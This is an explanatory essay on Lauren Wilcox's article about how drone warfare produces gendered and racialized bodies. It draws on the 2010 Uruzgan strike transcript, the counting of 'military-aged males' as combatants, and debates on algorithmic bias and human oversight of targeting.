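# Lauren Wilcox's "Embodying algorithmic war": gender, race and the body in drone warfare

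## What is the article, and what background does it assume?

"Embodying algorithmic war: Gender, race, and the posthuman in drone warfare" is a journal article by Lauren Wilcox, a political theorist at the University of Cambridge. It is about the US drone campaigns of the early twenty-first century and the data analysis that came with them. Supporters and critics alike often described these campaigns as war without human bodies, at least on the American side. Wilcox (2017), in *Embodying Algorithmic War*, argues that drone warfare is "both embodied and embodying". She means that it depends on bodies, including those of drone pilots and observers, and that it also makes people into bodies of a certain kind, as when a man counts as a fighter because of his sex and apparent age. Her main case is an air strike that killed 23 people in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010. She concludes that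 algorithms use gender in the killing rather than removing it from war.

The article appeared in *Security Dialogue* 48(1), pages 11 to 28, online on 7 September 2016 and in print in February 2017. Louise Amoore, a geographer, and Rita Raley, a scholar of English, edited the issue, which was on algorithms and security. In their introduction, *Securing with algorithms* (2017), they complain that security scholars had debated algorithms largely without drawing on decades of feminist and posthuman work on science and the military. They call Wilcox's article a "powerful corrective" to the idea that algorithms act without bodies.

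Wilcox had been working on the problem for some years. Her University of Minnesota dissertation, *The Body of International Relations* (2011), grew into the book *Bodies of Violence* (2015), which won two awards from sections of the International Studies Association. She now directs the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies, where she is also an associate professor, according to the centre's *Centre Director, UCCGS*.

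The book begins by observing that war consists of injuring bodies, yet the academic study of war has said little about them. Wilcox argues that security scholars treat a body as a natural organism that matters to politics only when it lives or dies. She wants to show that violence also shapes what people take a body to be. For example, opponents of force-feeding at Guantánamo Bay called it an assault on the prisoners' bodies, while defenders called it lifesaving care. Wilcox thinks both sides missed that force-feeding turned hunger strikers into dependants, which made the practice easier for a worried public to accept. A later chapter applies the same reasoning to precision bombing and drones.

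### Who flies, who watches, who decides

Around 2010, two crews took turns controlling a US Predator or Reaper, the two main armed drones, on each flight. A launch and recovery crew at a base near the war zone launched the aircraft over a direct antenna link. A remote crew, often in Nevada, took control half an hour after take-off and handed it back half an hour before landing. The remote crew sat in a building about the size of a trailer, surrounded by screens. The pilot flew the aircraft and released its missiles, while the sensor operator ran the cameras and held a laser on the target to guide the missile.

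As Wilcox describes it, troops on the ground, commanders in Afghanistan or Iraq, and intelligence analysts thousands of miles away could also monitor the video and give the crew feedback or orders. When surveillance lasted many hours or days, legal advisers reviewed the images too.

The military calls the sequence that ends in a strike the "kill chain": identify a target, send forces or weapons to it, decide on the attack and order it, and destroy the target. The drone's crew interpreted what it saw and shared in the decision with the chain of command, under the rules of engagement in force at the time. After a strike, the crew kept the drone overhead to confirm the death. Other aircraft sometimes fired instead of the drone, as helicopters did in Uruzgan. The CIA ran a separate campaign in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen from its headquarters in Virginia. Its former chief counsel, John Rizzo,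 said that each strike in that campaign needed his approval and that of ten other agency lawyers.

Wilcox calls this whole system a drone assemblage. It includes the aircraft and sensors, the software, the crews, analysts and commanders, and the rules that connect them. The US Air Force also stressed the people involved, for its own reasons. It replaced the term "unmanned" with "remotely piloted", and one of its colonels, Hernando Ortega, said the aircraft were "manned to the hilt".

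Crews compared the view from a Predator drone to looking through a soda straw. But in 2011 the Air Force deployed Gorgon Stare, a set of nine cameras on one drone that could follow movement across a whole town and send up to 65 images to different users. The military soon had more footage than it could use, which was the main reason it brought in software. It turned to DARPA, its advanced research agency, for tools to automate the cameras and help process the data.

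### Named targets, signature strikes and military-aged males

Some drone strikes targeted a particular person. Under President Obama, government agencies discussed "nominations" for a list of targets and the president approved them. A signature strike is an attack on people whose identity is unknown but whose observed behaviour matches a pattern that the attacker treats as hostile. The CIA once had a rule of thumb that it must know a suspect's name, but it dropped the rule. A 2010 press report that Wilcox cites counted more than twelve mid- or low-level fighters killed for every named target. That ratio needs care because it is disputed whether the unnamed dead were fighters.

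Signature strikes are based on a "pattern of life", a record of someone's movements and contacts that analysts build from surveillance, such as video and phone metadata, and use to judge whether the person is a threat. The metadata show who contacts whom but not what they say. The CIA kept its criteria secret, though the *Washington Post* reported in 2011 that travelling in or out of an Al Qaeda compound was among the "signatures". The method can identify the wrong person, because metadata identify a SIM card, which someone other than the suspect may be carrying. Wilcox acknowledges that it can also protect bystanders, since analysts who know a target's routine can time a strike for when nobody else is near.

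In *Algorithmic War*, an earlier article about airports, borders and subways after the attacks of September 2001, Amoore traces this way of reasoning to a 1992 lunch between Rakesh Agrawal, a researcher at IBM, and an executive of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Agrawal proposed searching sales records for "association rules", such as how often a basket with bread and butter also contains milk. A decade later, US agencies were using the technique on travellers and payments. An association rule shows that things tend to occur together but not why, which is harmless when a shop is arranging its shelves. Amoore argues that it becomes a form of guilt by association when applied to people. A signature strike is the extreme case, since it treats a man as a militant because he moves as militants do.

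In the 2015 book, Wilcox claims only that algorithms "at least partially" determine a pattern of life, and the operation she describes, which involves many people, supports this. "Algorithmic" in the article's title therefore does not mean that a computer picked the targets.

"Military-aged male" is a US military label for men and older boys who look old enough to fight, and officials often treated it as a sign of combatant status. The label could matter before a strike, because Obama administration officials defended the assumption that males travelling in areas of Al Qaeda activity were involved in terrorism. Citing 2012 reporting by Jo Becker and Scott Shane, Wilcox writes that after strikes in Pakistan, the government counted the military-age males killed by drones as combatants. Officials presumed women to be non-combatants, so a woman's death counted as an error.

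Wilcox concludes that the question of what a person had done became "meaningless". That seems too strong for the choice of targets, since a pattern of life is a record of conduct, however thin. It is much more accurate for the counting of the dead, where people could be classified by sex and age without any evidence of what they had done.

### The view that Wilcox opposes

Writing about drones at the time combined two complaints. The first was that drones made killing seem unreal to those who did it. *Drone Personnel* (2017) collects typical statements of this view. Joseph Pugliese described a "causal disconnect" between the operator and the killing, Medea Benjamin wrote of a blurred line between virtual and real worlds, and James Der Derian described a war with the properties of a game and "few bodies". The second complaint was that machines were taking over. Peter W. Singer, whose book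 *Wired for War* introduced many readers to military robotics, said that humankind was beginning to lose its 5,000-year monopoly on fighting war.

Wilcox objects that this treats "the human" as known and fixed, so that any gain for technology must be a loss for humanity. In the article she asks, in a line that Amoore and Raley quote, "how bodies are corporealized in drone assemblages", rather than how far drone warfare is embodied or disembodied. To corporealize is to give bodily form. The question covers both the pilot in Nevada and the figure on the screen.

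Amoore and Raley doubt that keeping a human in the loop would solve much. This remedy, which requires a person to approve a machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it, is the natural one if the problem is that machines have displaced people. Their reason is that the system selects what that person sees, and it already reflects many earlier human choices, such as which data to train on and how sensitive to make the detector. Amoore and Raley add that the detached, self-governing human this remedy relies on has already presided over plenty of violence.

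The worry that Wilcox criticises has some basis, however. The Defense Department had said that it wanted humans "on the loop", monitoring a weapon and overriding it if necessary but no longer controlling each step. One can accept everything she says about bodies and still want an identifiable person with the authority to stop a strike and the duty to answer for it.

### Haraway and Hayles

Wilcox relies on two American theorists for her alternative. The first is Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacks what she calls the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere", the pretence that an observer can see the whole world without occupying any place in it. She argues that all vision belongs to some body in some position, and that this holds for instruments too. A spy satellite's camera has its own "active, partial way of organizing worlds",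 as does an insect's compound eye.

Haraway defends objectivity rather than claiming that everything is a matter of opinion. She had grown nervous of theories that reduced science to rhetoric and power, and she wanted "faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She proposes that objectivity comes from admitting where one stands, because only an observer with a location can be held to account for what he or she sees. Drone video makes the god trick about as tempting as any technology could. In Wilcox's reading, people accept the view from above as plain truth and don't examine the training and expectations of those who interpret it.

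The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles makes a related argument about information. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) asks how information "lost its body", or how people came to think of it as separate from any material that carries it. Part of her answer is that Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information mathematically in the 1940s in a way that left out the carrier. She writes that it was then a small step to imagining information as a bodiless fluid that could pour from one container into another without changing. The roboticist Hans Moravec took that step when he proposed that a person's mind could be downloaded into a computer and wake up exactly the same. Hayles found this idea a nightmare, and argues that the particular character of thought depends on the body that does the thinking.

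She also noticed that gender was part of Alan Turing's imitation game from the start. His 1950 paper on machine intelligence describes a game in which a questioner reads typed answers from another room and must tell a machine from a human being. In the version he gave first, the questioner must tell a man from a woman. The drone analyst is in a somewhat similar position, deciding from signals on a screen what sort of body is at the other end.

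"Posthuman" is an ambiguous word in this literature, partly because of Hayles. She uses it for a view of the human being as joined to intelligent machines, with no absolute line between organism and mechanism. She says this view also assumes that pattern matters more than flesh, an assumption she sets out to correct. Wilcox accepts both the link between humans and machines and Hayles's correction. For Wilcox, the posthuman is the human bound up with machines and other beings, with no fixed border between nature and technology. She quotes the line "The machine is us, our processes, an aspect of our embodiment" from Haraway's earlier writing on the cyborg. On this account, drone operators who report feeling that the aircraft is part of themselves are describing their situation fairly accurately.

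Wilcox writes as a feminist posthumanist and disagrees with people who take "posthuman war" to mean war without humans. In an outline of her next book, published in 2017 by CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities research centre, she notes a criticism from critical race and feminist theorists that ideas of the posthuman implicitly reproduce an idea of "the human" that relies on race and gender. She keeps the theory and treats the criticism as a problem to work on.

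### Necropolitics

Finally, the article assumes some familiarity with necropolitics, a term the Cameroonian political theorist Achille Mbembe coined in a 2003 essay for power that works by deciding which populations may be killed. In *New Books* (2020), an extract from his later book on the subject, Mbembe writes that the ultimate expression of sovereignty lies in the capacity "to dictate who is able to live and who must die". Critical Legal Thinking's *Achille Mbembe* (2020) explains that Mbembe was radicalizing Michel Foucault's concept of biopolitics, which concerns power that manages and fosters life.

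For Foucault, racism marks the break between those who must live and those who must die. Wilcox used that definition in 2015 to describe drone targets, whose killers justify the deaths as protecting other people. In the article, she argues that drone warfare reproduces gendered and racialized bodies, and that these bodies make a "necropolitics of massacre" possible.

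## How does the article say drone warfare produces gendered and racialized bodies?

Wilcox argues that sensors, software and crews turn a living person into something they can classify, such as a track on a map or a shape on a screen, and that the classification then governs what they may do to that person. She does not deny that the person already had a body. But a farmer classified as a "military-aged male" acquires a new kind of body in the sense that a crew may now attack it.

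Wilcox asks how drone assemblages make bodies, rather than whether drone war is embodied. She describes the turn to data and machine intelligence as itself "a form of embodiment". Her approach allows that automation can give sexism and racism new ways to operate, whereas the older question implies that each step towards automation takes some of the body out of war, and presumably some of the sexism and racism with it. The account that follows relies on her abstract and on passages that other scholars quote or describe.

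Wilcox names three modes of embodiment: algorithmic, visual and affective. The geographer Derek Gregory, in *Eyes in the sky*, calls their joint effect "somatic abstraction", which means leaving the flesh behind. A person becomes a moving target or a stream of data until the missile hits, when the process abruptly reverses.

### Data, images and feelings

The algorithmic mode begins with traces such as phone contacts and journeys. Gregory describes how, in Pakistan's tribal areas, remote sensors registered people's scattered actions and intelligence agencies reassembled them into what the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou calls "schematic bodies". Each had a codename and an index number, and drones then followed it. The result is a judgement that somebody's pattern of life resembles a militant's. *Military age males in US drone strikes*, from the British charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV),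 adds that the judgement is often about the future, since a signature strike can kill a man for what his behaviour suggests he will do.

Gender enters when analysts sort the people behind phone metadata, which do not themselves indicate sex, using the blunt category of "military-age male". Shoker (2018) explains in *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* that the label recalls the draft but covers all boys and men aged sixteen and over, including civilians.

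Drone warfare racializes bodies through its standard of normal behaviour. Christiane Wilke, whom Gregory quotes, argues that civilians under surveillance must conform to "gendered and racialized expectations of mobility" and must never be out of place. Nobody tells them what the expectations are, and she adds that people in the countries that wage these wars carry no such burden. The presence of armed groups, whatever the race of the inhabitants, is a fair explanation of where the United States flies drones, but it explains less well why a man who lives there should have to prove by his daily routine that he is harmless. Still, the case for race is less direct than the case for gender, because "military-aged male" names a sex and an age but not a race.

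In the visual mode, crews watch video and sort the people in it into types, such as a man, a woman, a child or someone with a gun. Crews usually say that they sit eighteen inches from the screen, and they can follow individuals before and after a strike. But the video has no sound, and Nasser Hussain, in an essay that Gregory quotes, thinks this is partly why the figures "seem unalive, even before they are killed". Because crews cannot hear people talk, they have to judge sex by clothing and build. Gregory describes the role of race in this viewing as "digital Orientalism", after Edward Said's work on how Europeans made a spectacle of the East. He argues that the people on the screen remain irredeemably foreign to those watching, so he is unconvinced by a scene in George Brant's play *Grounded* in which a drone pilot looks at a target's daughter and sees her own daughter's face.

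Theorists use "affect" to mean feelings and bodily states that shape what people perceive before they have reasoned about it. In the affective mode, fear, eagerness and suspicion shape how a crew interprets an ambiguous image, such as whether a man who stops by the road is resting or planting a bomb. Gregory argues that some crews, far from danger themselves, are keener to strike when they believe that troops on the ground are at risk. Gender and race help determine whom crews see as a threat, since an anxious crew may take a group of Afghan men for a squad but is unlikely to take a group of women for one. Some operators find the work upsetting, while a sensor operator nicknamed "Sparkle" said after one strike that it was "just a dead body".

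These modes can also reinforce one another. Suppose a phone trace leads a crew to expect a fighter. Because of that expectation, they see a blurred object as a rifle, and the rifle goes into the file as further evidence against the phone's owner. An analyst who reads the file sees separate sources that seem to agree, though they all rest on the same assumption about men of that age in that district. Wilcox's scheme is perhaps most useful for helping to explain how a weak presumption can come to look like solid intelligence.

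### The perfectible algorithm and the count of the dead

Wilcox argues that gender exposes a flaw in the "supposed perfectibility of the algorithm", the hope many people had that software would remove prejudice from security work because it uses only data about conduct and engineers can improve it with each correction. By gender she means both a way in which people live and appear to others and a category that analysts use. Both remain when software is introduced, and algorithmic war, in her words, puts gender "into the service of the violence it enables".

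Wilcox makes the same objection to the view of drones as "sublime technologies of perfect analysis and vision". Officials continued to talk this way after she wrote. Lucy Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, quotes Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, whose agency took over the Pentagon's main AI project for drone video in 2022. He said it would provide "millions of eyes to see the unseen".

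The clearest example of the flaw is how American officials reportedly counted the dead. In *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, Becker and Shane (2012) reported for the *New York Times* that President Obama had accepted a CIA method of counting civilian casualties. According to several administration officials, the method in effect presumed that any man of fighting age who died in a strike zone was a combatant, unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death. Counterterrorism officials thought it simple logic that people in such places were probably up to no good. An official outside the CIA called the method guilt by association and complained, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

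The White House declined to comment on the record, but an official anonymously told ProPublica that the report was "not wrong" as a general matter (*Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*). He gave the example of a house where the government knew that people were making explosives or plotting an attack, and so assumed that all the men inside were involved. This is much narrower than assuming the same of every man in a strike zone. It was also unclear whether the method applied to all covert strikes or only to the CIA's.

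In July 2016, two months before Wilcox's article appeared online, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. In a footnote, the office wrote that "it is not the case that all military-aged males" near a target count as combatants. It reported that 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. It acknowledged that outside organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths ran from more than 200 to slightly more than 900.

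The footnote by itself settles little, because even a rule that presumed men guilty unless evidence cleared them would not treat *all* of them as combatants. More importantly, ODNI wrote in the summary that its non-combatant figures included deaths where there was "an insufficient basis" for assessing the dead person as a combatant. This would reverse the burden of proof that Becker and Shane described. Whether it did in practice depends on what analysts accepted as a sufficient basis, and ODNI did not discuss individual strikes. The 2012 reporting is therefore good evidence of how some officials counted at the time, but weaker evidence of a fixed rule throughout Obama's presidency. The ODNI figures also exclude Afghanistan, so they are not evidence of how deaths in Uruzgan were counted.

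### How a label can hide its own errors

An invented example shows why a counting rule matters for software. A strike kills four women and children and six adult men, one of whom is a fighter, so nine of the dead are civilians. If officials count every adult man as a combatant, they will record six combatants and four civilians. The rule leaves out five civilian deaths even if nobody lies about any particular person.

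Suppose an engineer uses this record to score a program that watched the same ten people before the strike and marked the six men as hostile and the other four people as harmless. The program matches the record on all ten people, but it was right about only five of them, the fighter and the four women and children. The other five men were civilians. A second program that marked only the fighter as hostile would have been right about everyone, yet the engineer would score it five out of ten, conclude that it had missed five militants, and pick the first program, which is worse. A thousand more strikes like this one would not help, since each would add the same mistake to the record and the program would get very good at recognising men, not fighters.

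The label rests on a mistake about proportions. Even if nearly all the fighters in a district are men, most of the men may not be fighters. In another invented case, a district has 1,000 men, 1,000 women and 20 fighters, all male. Learning that someone is a man raises the chance that he is a fighter from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Officials could reply that they presumed guilt only near known terrorist activity. The proportion is no doubt higher there, but they would need to know how much higher, and a rule that records the dead men as combatants destroys the evidence for working that out. *Sex and drone strikes*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, similarly argues that treating adult men as militants undermines the casualty records people need to evaluate an attack.

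### Would better data remove the bias?

The obvious reply is to correct the label. If investigators establish that five of the six men were civilians and change the record, the first program's score falls to five out of ten and the second program has the higher score. In 2021 remarks that Suchman quotes, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued more generally that people misidentify targets in battle all the time and that artificial intelligence might do better. He called this a hypothesis still to be proven, but thought there was a "moral imperative to at least pursue" it.

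Suchman answers that the word "precision" obscures the difference between whether a weapon hits what its operator aimed at and whether the operator was right to aim at it. A missile can hit exactly the man it was aimed at even if he was the wrong target. Better identification also requires "ground truth", the engineering term for a set of examples that people have labelled in advance and treat as correct. For Project Maven, the Pentagon project that Sharp's agency took over, people labelled 150,000 images by hand using 38 categories, including "ISIS pickup truck". Whether a truck belongs in that category depends on who owns it and what they do with it, which a picture may not show. Suchman concludes that an automated system is limited by the knowledge that went into it.

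The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a similar argument about military AI. One of its examples is an image recognition system that fails to identify a baby as a person. It argues that such failures "are not simply engineering or policy problems", because they have roots in existing stereotypes and inequalities. That seems right, but they are still partly engineering problems, and engineers can do a lot about them, such as training the system on more pictures of babies.

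All of this shows that a label can carry prejudice into a system, but not that the prejudice can't be removed. In the invented strike, correcting the record solves the problem completely. Some of Suchman's own evidence even suggests that better information could help. She cites the journalist Azmat Khan, whose team analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths in the air war against ISIS. Khan also spent five years investigating on the ground and found death rates far above the military's. Suchman takes this as a sign that the trouble lies in how the military frames its targets rather than in a lack of information. But Khan got better information by looking for it, and a military that wanted accurate labels could pay people to do the same.

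The claim that some bias would survive any correction has stronger support. Under ODNI's criteria, whether someone belongs to an armed group depends on things like whether he performs a soldier's functions for it or gives orders within it. Cameras rarely capture these directly, so a program must rely on signs that tend to accompany them, and many of those signs also correlate with being a man in a certain place. If most drivers in a district are men and the program treats driving at night as suspicious, deleting the column for sex will achieve little. Predictions are also hard to correct, because when an attacker kills a man for what he seemed likely to do, no investigator can find out what he would have done, and so there is no correct label to record.

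Wilcox gives good reason to doubt that correcting a system's biases will ever make it neutral, but it would take a further argument to show that the corrections are not worth making. Bias comes in degrees. Investigators can often compare how many male and female civilians a system wrongly marks as hostile, and a system that makes fewer such mistakes is better than one that makes more. Wilcox's phrase "supposed perfectibility" is compatible with this conclusion.

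### Who answers for the decision?

If prejudice can enter through the label, a person who approves the program's output may not catch it. In the invented strike, a reviewer who had learned the same rule would confirm that the six marked figures were adult men and approve the attack.

Amoore and Raley use Wilcox's article to argue against relying on the human in the loop. They write that her insights suggest an ethics that "could never be captured by an appeal to the critical judgement" of such a person. Adapting a remark by Hayles, they argue that the danger lies in pretending that the pilot or analyst is separate from the machinery, rather than in the pilot or analyst being posthuman. On their account, the observer is a composite of people and machines, and nobody can say exactly where the decision happened.

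This makes blame hard to assign, because every member of a composite can point to the others. Amoore and Raley ask who takes responsibility for an algorithm's errors but do not name anyone. Wilcox may offer more help here. In a line they quote from her discussion of the drone operator's responsibility, she insists that "the question of the embodiment of decisionmaking remains vitally important". If decisions are embodied, they are made by particular people with particular training and a place in the chain of command. Read this way, her argument means that an investigator has more people to question. Amoore and Raley also hold that algorithmic systems "are in fact not inscrutable", even if the analyst who receives a result cannot trace how it came about. An inquiry can ask, for example, who chose the training data.

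According to Becker and Shane, Obama signed off on every strike in Yemen and Somalia and on about a third of those in Pakistan, and his aides said he believed he should take moral responsibility for them. So there was a very senior human in the loop, and he accepted the counting rule. This supports the doubt that approval is much of a safeguard, but not the idea that responsibility had dissolved into the system. Obama could have rejected the method, the CIA could have used another, and the officials who objected to it knew to complain to the White House. The crews had no say in how Washington counted the dead, but they did have to decide whether to voice a doubt about the people on their screens.

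## What happened in Uruzgan in 2010, and does it support the argument?

On 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters destroyed three vehicles in the mountains of southern Afghanistan after a Predator crew in Nevada followed them for more than three hours. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. They came from poor villages in Daikundi province and included men hoping to find work in Iran, students going back to university and parents taking children to see relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

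The strike is famous largely because the public can read what the crew said. Wilcox draws on the military's transcript of the crew's conversations, which Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. An army team under Major General Timothy McHale compiled a file of more than 2,000 pages, which Gregory later worked through in a series of essays on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, beginning with *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. He concedes that a helicopter attack is an odd test case for drone warfare, but answers that the military organised the attack around the Predator's video.

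### The vehicles

Shortly before three in the morning, helicopters landed a 12-man US special forces team near the village of Khod, along with about 50 Afghan police and soldiers. They had come to look for a bomb factory but could not start searching until daylight. While they waited, as Gregory describes in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), they overheard radio messages calling Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. The team had reason to be afraid, because it had exchanged fire with the Taliban 22 times on its previous tour and its base was named after a captain killed by a roadside bomb six months earlier.

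At 4:54 a gunship spotted headlights five or six kilometres from the nearest troops. The team's air controller, who passed messages between the ground commander and the aircraft, answered that "those vehicles are bad". At 5:12 he said they needed to destroy the vehicles "and all the people associated with them". The Predator's crew had only just begun to watch. Its pilot described the people on his screen as moving "tactically". He later told McHale that he was contrasting this with the "random manner that you would expect normal civilians to move". The ground commander held off because the vehicles were far away and nobody had identified enough weapons.

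The gunship ran low on fuel and left at 5:34. Around then the Predator crew thought they saw a rifle and, as Gregory notes in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, began to call the passengers "MAMs", for military-aged males. Until then the crew had called them "individuals", "passengers" and "guys".

Two minutes later, video analysts in Florida reported a child near one of the vehicles. The sensor operator doubted that "they have kids out at this hour" and suggested it was a teenager. When the analysts added that the child was helping the men load, the pilot said, "that means he's guilty". He also complained, "Why didn't he say possible child?" The analysts then reported two children, and the pilot told the air controller that there were "two possible children". Soon afterwards the crew saw what looked like a scuffle and reported the "potential use of human shields".

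Around 7:30 the pilot passed on the analysts' fuller count of "21 MAMs [military-aged males], no females, two possible children". The air controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the analysts, the crew said early teens. The analysts then revised their count to one adolescent, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous". He later told McHale that a military-aged male could be as young as 13.

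The words "no females" deserve particular suspicion. The sensor operator usually kept the camera on the lead pickup, where the passengers in the open back were all male, while the women and children were in the other two vehicles. Gregory also notes that the Predator's camera system was not good enough to identify a person's gender within a group. So "no females" could only mean that nobody had recognised a woman, but to the air controller, who had no video, it sounded like a finding that no women were present. The words came from the analysts, who were generally more cautious than the crew.

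### The decision to fire

At about 5:40 the ground commander had asked for more aircraft by declaring an "AirTIC". This was an informal, precautionary version of "troops in contact", the signal that soldiers are exchanging fire with an enemy. The "Air" dropped out as the request moved between headquarters, and the helicopter crews took off believing a fight had already started. Two jets that the commander had not wanted then flew over, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod.

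The crew thought this might be an attempt to outflank the troops. An analyst in Florida wrote that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" ("blue" is the military's term for its own side). The pilot never passed this on. He told McHale that he had made the "most conservative call", meaning the one that kept American troops safe. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean not firing.

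Staff at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar also doubted the threat. A new duty officer took over at 7:35 and sent for a military lawyer. In *Eyes in the sky*, Gregory writes that the staff agreed to bring in another helicopter team to force the vehicles to stop and find out who was in them. Then at 8:20 a colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, telephoned Kandahar. He did not directly order a strike, but the commander who took the call understood that he wanted one.

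The two OH-58 helicopters fired at 8:46, after the ground commander cleared them to attack. Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, writes that the vehicles were by then 21 kilometres from Khod. The crew and analysts had watched for more than three hours and positively identified three weapons, in a country where many men carry a rifle.

### The bodies after the strike

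Seven minutes later, a safety observer who had joined the crew asked whether the people on the ground were wearing burqas. The sensor operator said it looked that way. The pilot answered, "They were all PIDed as males, though. No females in the group." The sensor operator then noticed someone who seemed to be wearing jewellery "like a girl, but he ain't".

"PID" stands for positive identification, which in US doctrine means reasonable certainty that something is a legitimate military target. The pilot was therefore using a targeting term to settle what sex people were. This exchange is probably the best evidence in the case for Wilcox's argument, because the crew saw signs of women but used the earlier classification to explain those signs away. They remained confident until 9:10, when their intelligence coordinator reported women and children and the analysts confirmed it.

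Gregory extends Wilcox's account to the treatment of the dead after the strike, writing that "even in death, the bodies were suspicious bodies." The special forces took three and a half hours to reach the site, where they searched the dead and their possessions for weapons and intelligence. Somebody, presumably from a nearby village, had already laid the bodies in a row and covered them. The team's explosives expert treated this as tampering and called the scene "contaminated". Investigators later marked up photographs of the wreckage and noted that bodies from one vehicle did not match the blast pattern.

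The survivors went to hospital by helicopter with forms that recorded their wounds and vital signs but, at first, no names. Gregory points out that medics fill in the same forms for injured American soldiers. This is an important qualification to the argument, because the medics reduced people to a few boxes on a form to keep them alive. Whether doing so is sinister depends on which categories the form contains and what somebody will do with the answers.

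The first public statement still divided the victims by sex and age. In *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan*, ISAF Joint Command (2010) announced for the NATO-led force that aircraft had engaged "a group of suspected insurgents" and that ground troops had then found women and children. The command regretted the loss of innocent lives but did not say that the dead men were civilians.

### How many people died

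Wilcox's abstract gives 23 deaths. This is consistent with *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010), which gave "up to 23" dead and 12 injured. The army made 23 compensation payments of $5,000 each to families of the dead. Gregory's *Eyes in the sky* gave 15 or 16 deaths, and Holder attributes "as many as sixteen" to the military's formal investigations. Press reports in the first days mostly gave 27, with some estimates as high as 33.

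The military therefore seems to have produced both the lower figure and the middle one. In his later essay, Gregory says the number is still unclear. Twenty-three is the most reasonable figure to use, since the army published it as an upper limit and paid compensation on that basis. It may not be exact, because villagers had moved the bodies before any investigator saw them, and some victims may have been hard to identify.

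### Who was to blame?

McHale's report heavily blamed the crew, finding that they had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). One of his investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target. The crew's commanding officer objected that the air controller had been eager for a strike before the crew was. A second investigation, by the Air Force, accepted that the crew's faulty communications had "clouded the picture" but found no improper bias towards using force.

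Gregory thinks McHale and the commanding officer both had a point, and the order of events supports him. The air controller wanted to destroy the vehicles at 5:12, about twenty minutes before the crew started to say "MAMs". The label therefore cannot have started the suspicion, but it made the suspicion harder to dislodge, because each report of a child now contradicted a settled description of the group.

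Other failures had little to do with gender or race. McHale listed ineffective command posts and badly defined terms among the causes, along with the crew's conduct and the ground commander's decision. The officer monitoring the operation overnight in Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks, and his superiors were asleep. The special forces had left behind the receiver that would have let them see the drone's video.

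Holder warns that the transcript makes these other causes easy to forget. It records everything the Predator crew said and heard, but includes other people only when they spoke to the crew over the radio. In his example, the sensor operator told the intelligence coordinator just before the strike, "Remember, Killchain!" The journalist Andrew Cockburn took this as a reminder to concentrate on the business at hand, which readers could easily assume was the killing. The safety observer told McHale's team it was a reminder to type "kill chain" into a chat room so people would stop posting irrelevant messages.

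### Allinson's reading

Jamie Allinson, a scholar of international politics, separately analyzed the strike in *The Necropolitics of Drones* (2015), using the same transcript. In a passage that Gregory quotes, Allinson identifies a logic by which everyone classified as a military-aged male poses "a lethal threat to be met with equally lethal violence".

Allinson and Wilcox both draw on the idea of necropolitics. Allinson's passage concerns what may be done to people once they are categorized as military-aged males, which is to kill them, while Wilcox is more interested in how people come to be in that category. Her question suits the evidence better, because so much of the transcript is argument over who belongs in it. Allinson's logic describes the crew well, but not the operation as a whole. If being a military-aged male had been enough to make someone a target, the ground commander would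 have had no reason to wait for evidence of weapons, nor the staff in Kandahar to plan a roadblock.

### What the case supports

The events in Uruzgan are strong evidence that drone crews make bodies by looking at them. The crew turned a blurred picture into a count of men, then treated the count as more reliable than the picture. Race, or at least ideas about Afghans, also fairly clearly played a role. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the sensor operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban, saying, "I mean, seriously, that's what they do". The air controller said the teenagers who fought alongside him were "not 15 years old by American standards". The crew also spent much of the night debating whether one vehicle was a Jeep or a Ford Explorer. Gregory suggests this was partly because they could see the vehicles better than the people and partly because the vehicles were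 more familiar to them.

The Afghan forces at Khod also thought the vehicles were coming to attack, because in their experience nobody drove down from there at night with headlights on. This complicates the argument, since local knowledge could lead to the same mistake as American prejudice.

The evidence for the affective mode is just as good. The pilot said he was "hoping we could make out a rifle", and Holder quotes a remark that one truck "would make a beautiful target". The feeling on the ground was closer to fear. The air controller was on his last mission before going home and admitted that his anxiety was high. But this strike supported troops on a battlefield, and Holder notes that it is the only US drone operation whose details are public. One strike can't show how often crews behave this way, or how the CIA chose its targets in Pakistan.

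The evidence for the algorithmic mode is weak. Gregory, replying to Wilcox, sees "little sign of the harvesting of metadata or the mobilisation of algorithms". He calls the attack "in effect, a signature strike", because it was provoked by how the vehicles' movements looked on video. There was talk of a wanted Taliban commander in the convoy, but nobody traced any signal to the vehicles. Gregory's later essays leave slightly more room for doubt. The Predator carried a device that could intercept and locate mobile phones, and redactions in the file hide whether it played any part.

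The closest thing to data analysis was the ground commander's own reasoning. He testified that for every insurgent radio message "there was an equal ground reaction" from the vehicles. For instance, the team overheard an order to move towards Khod at about the time the passengers were climbing back in. According to the Air Force investigation, this apparent correlation was the strongest element in his decision. It resembles the association rules that Amoore describes, but the commander inferred it himself from listening to a radio, without any software.

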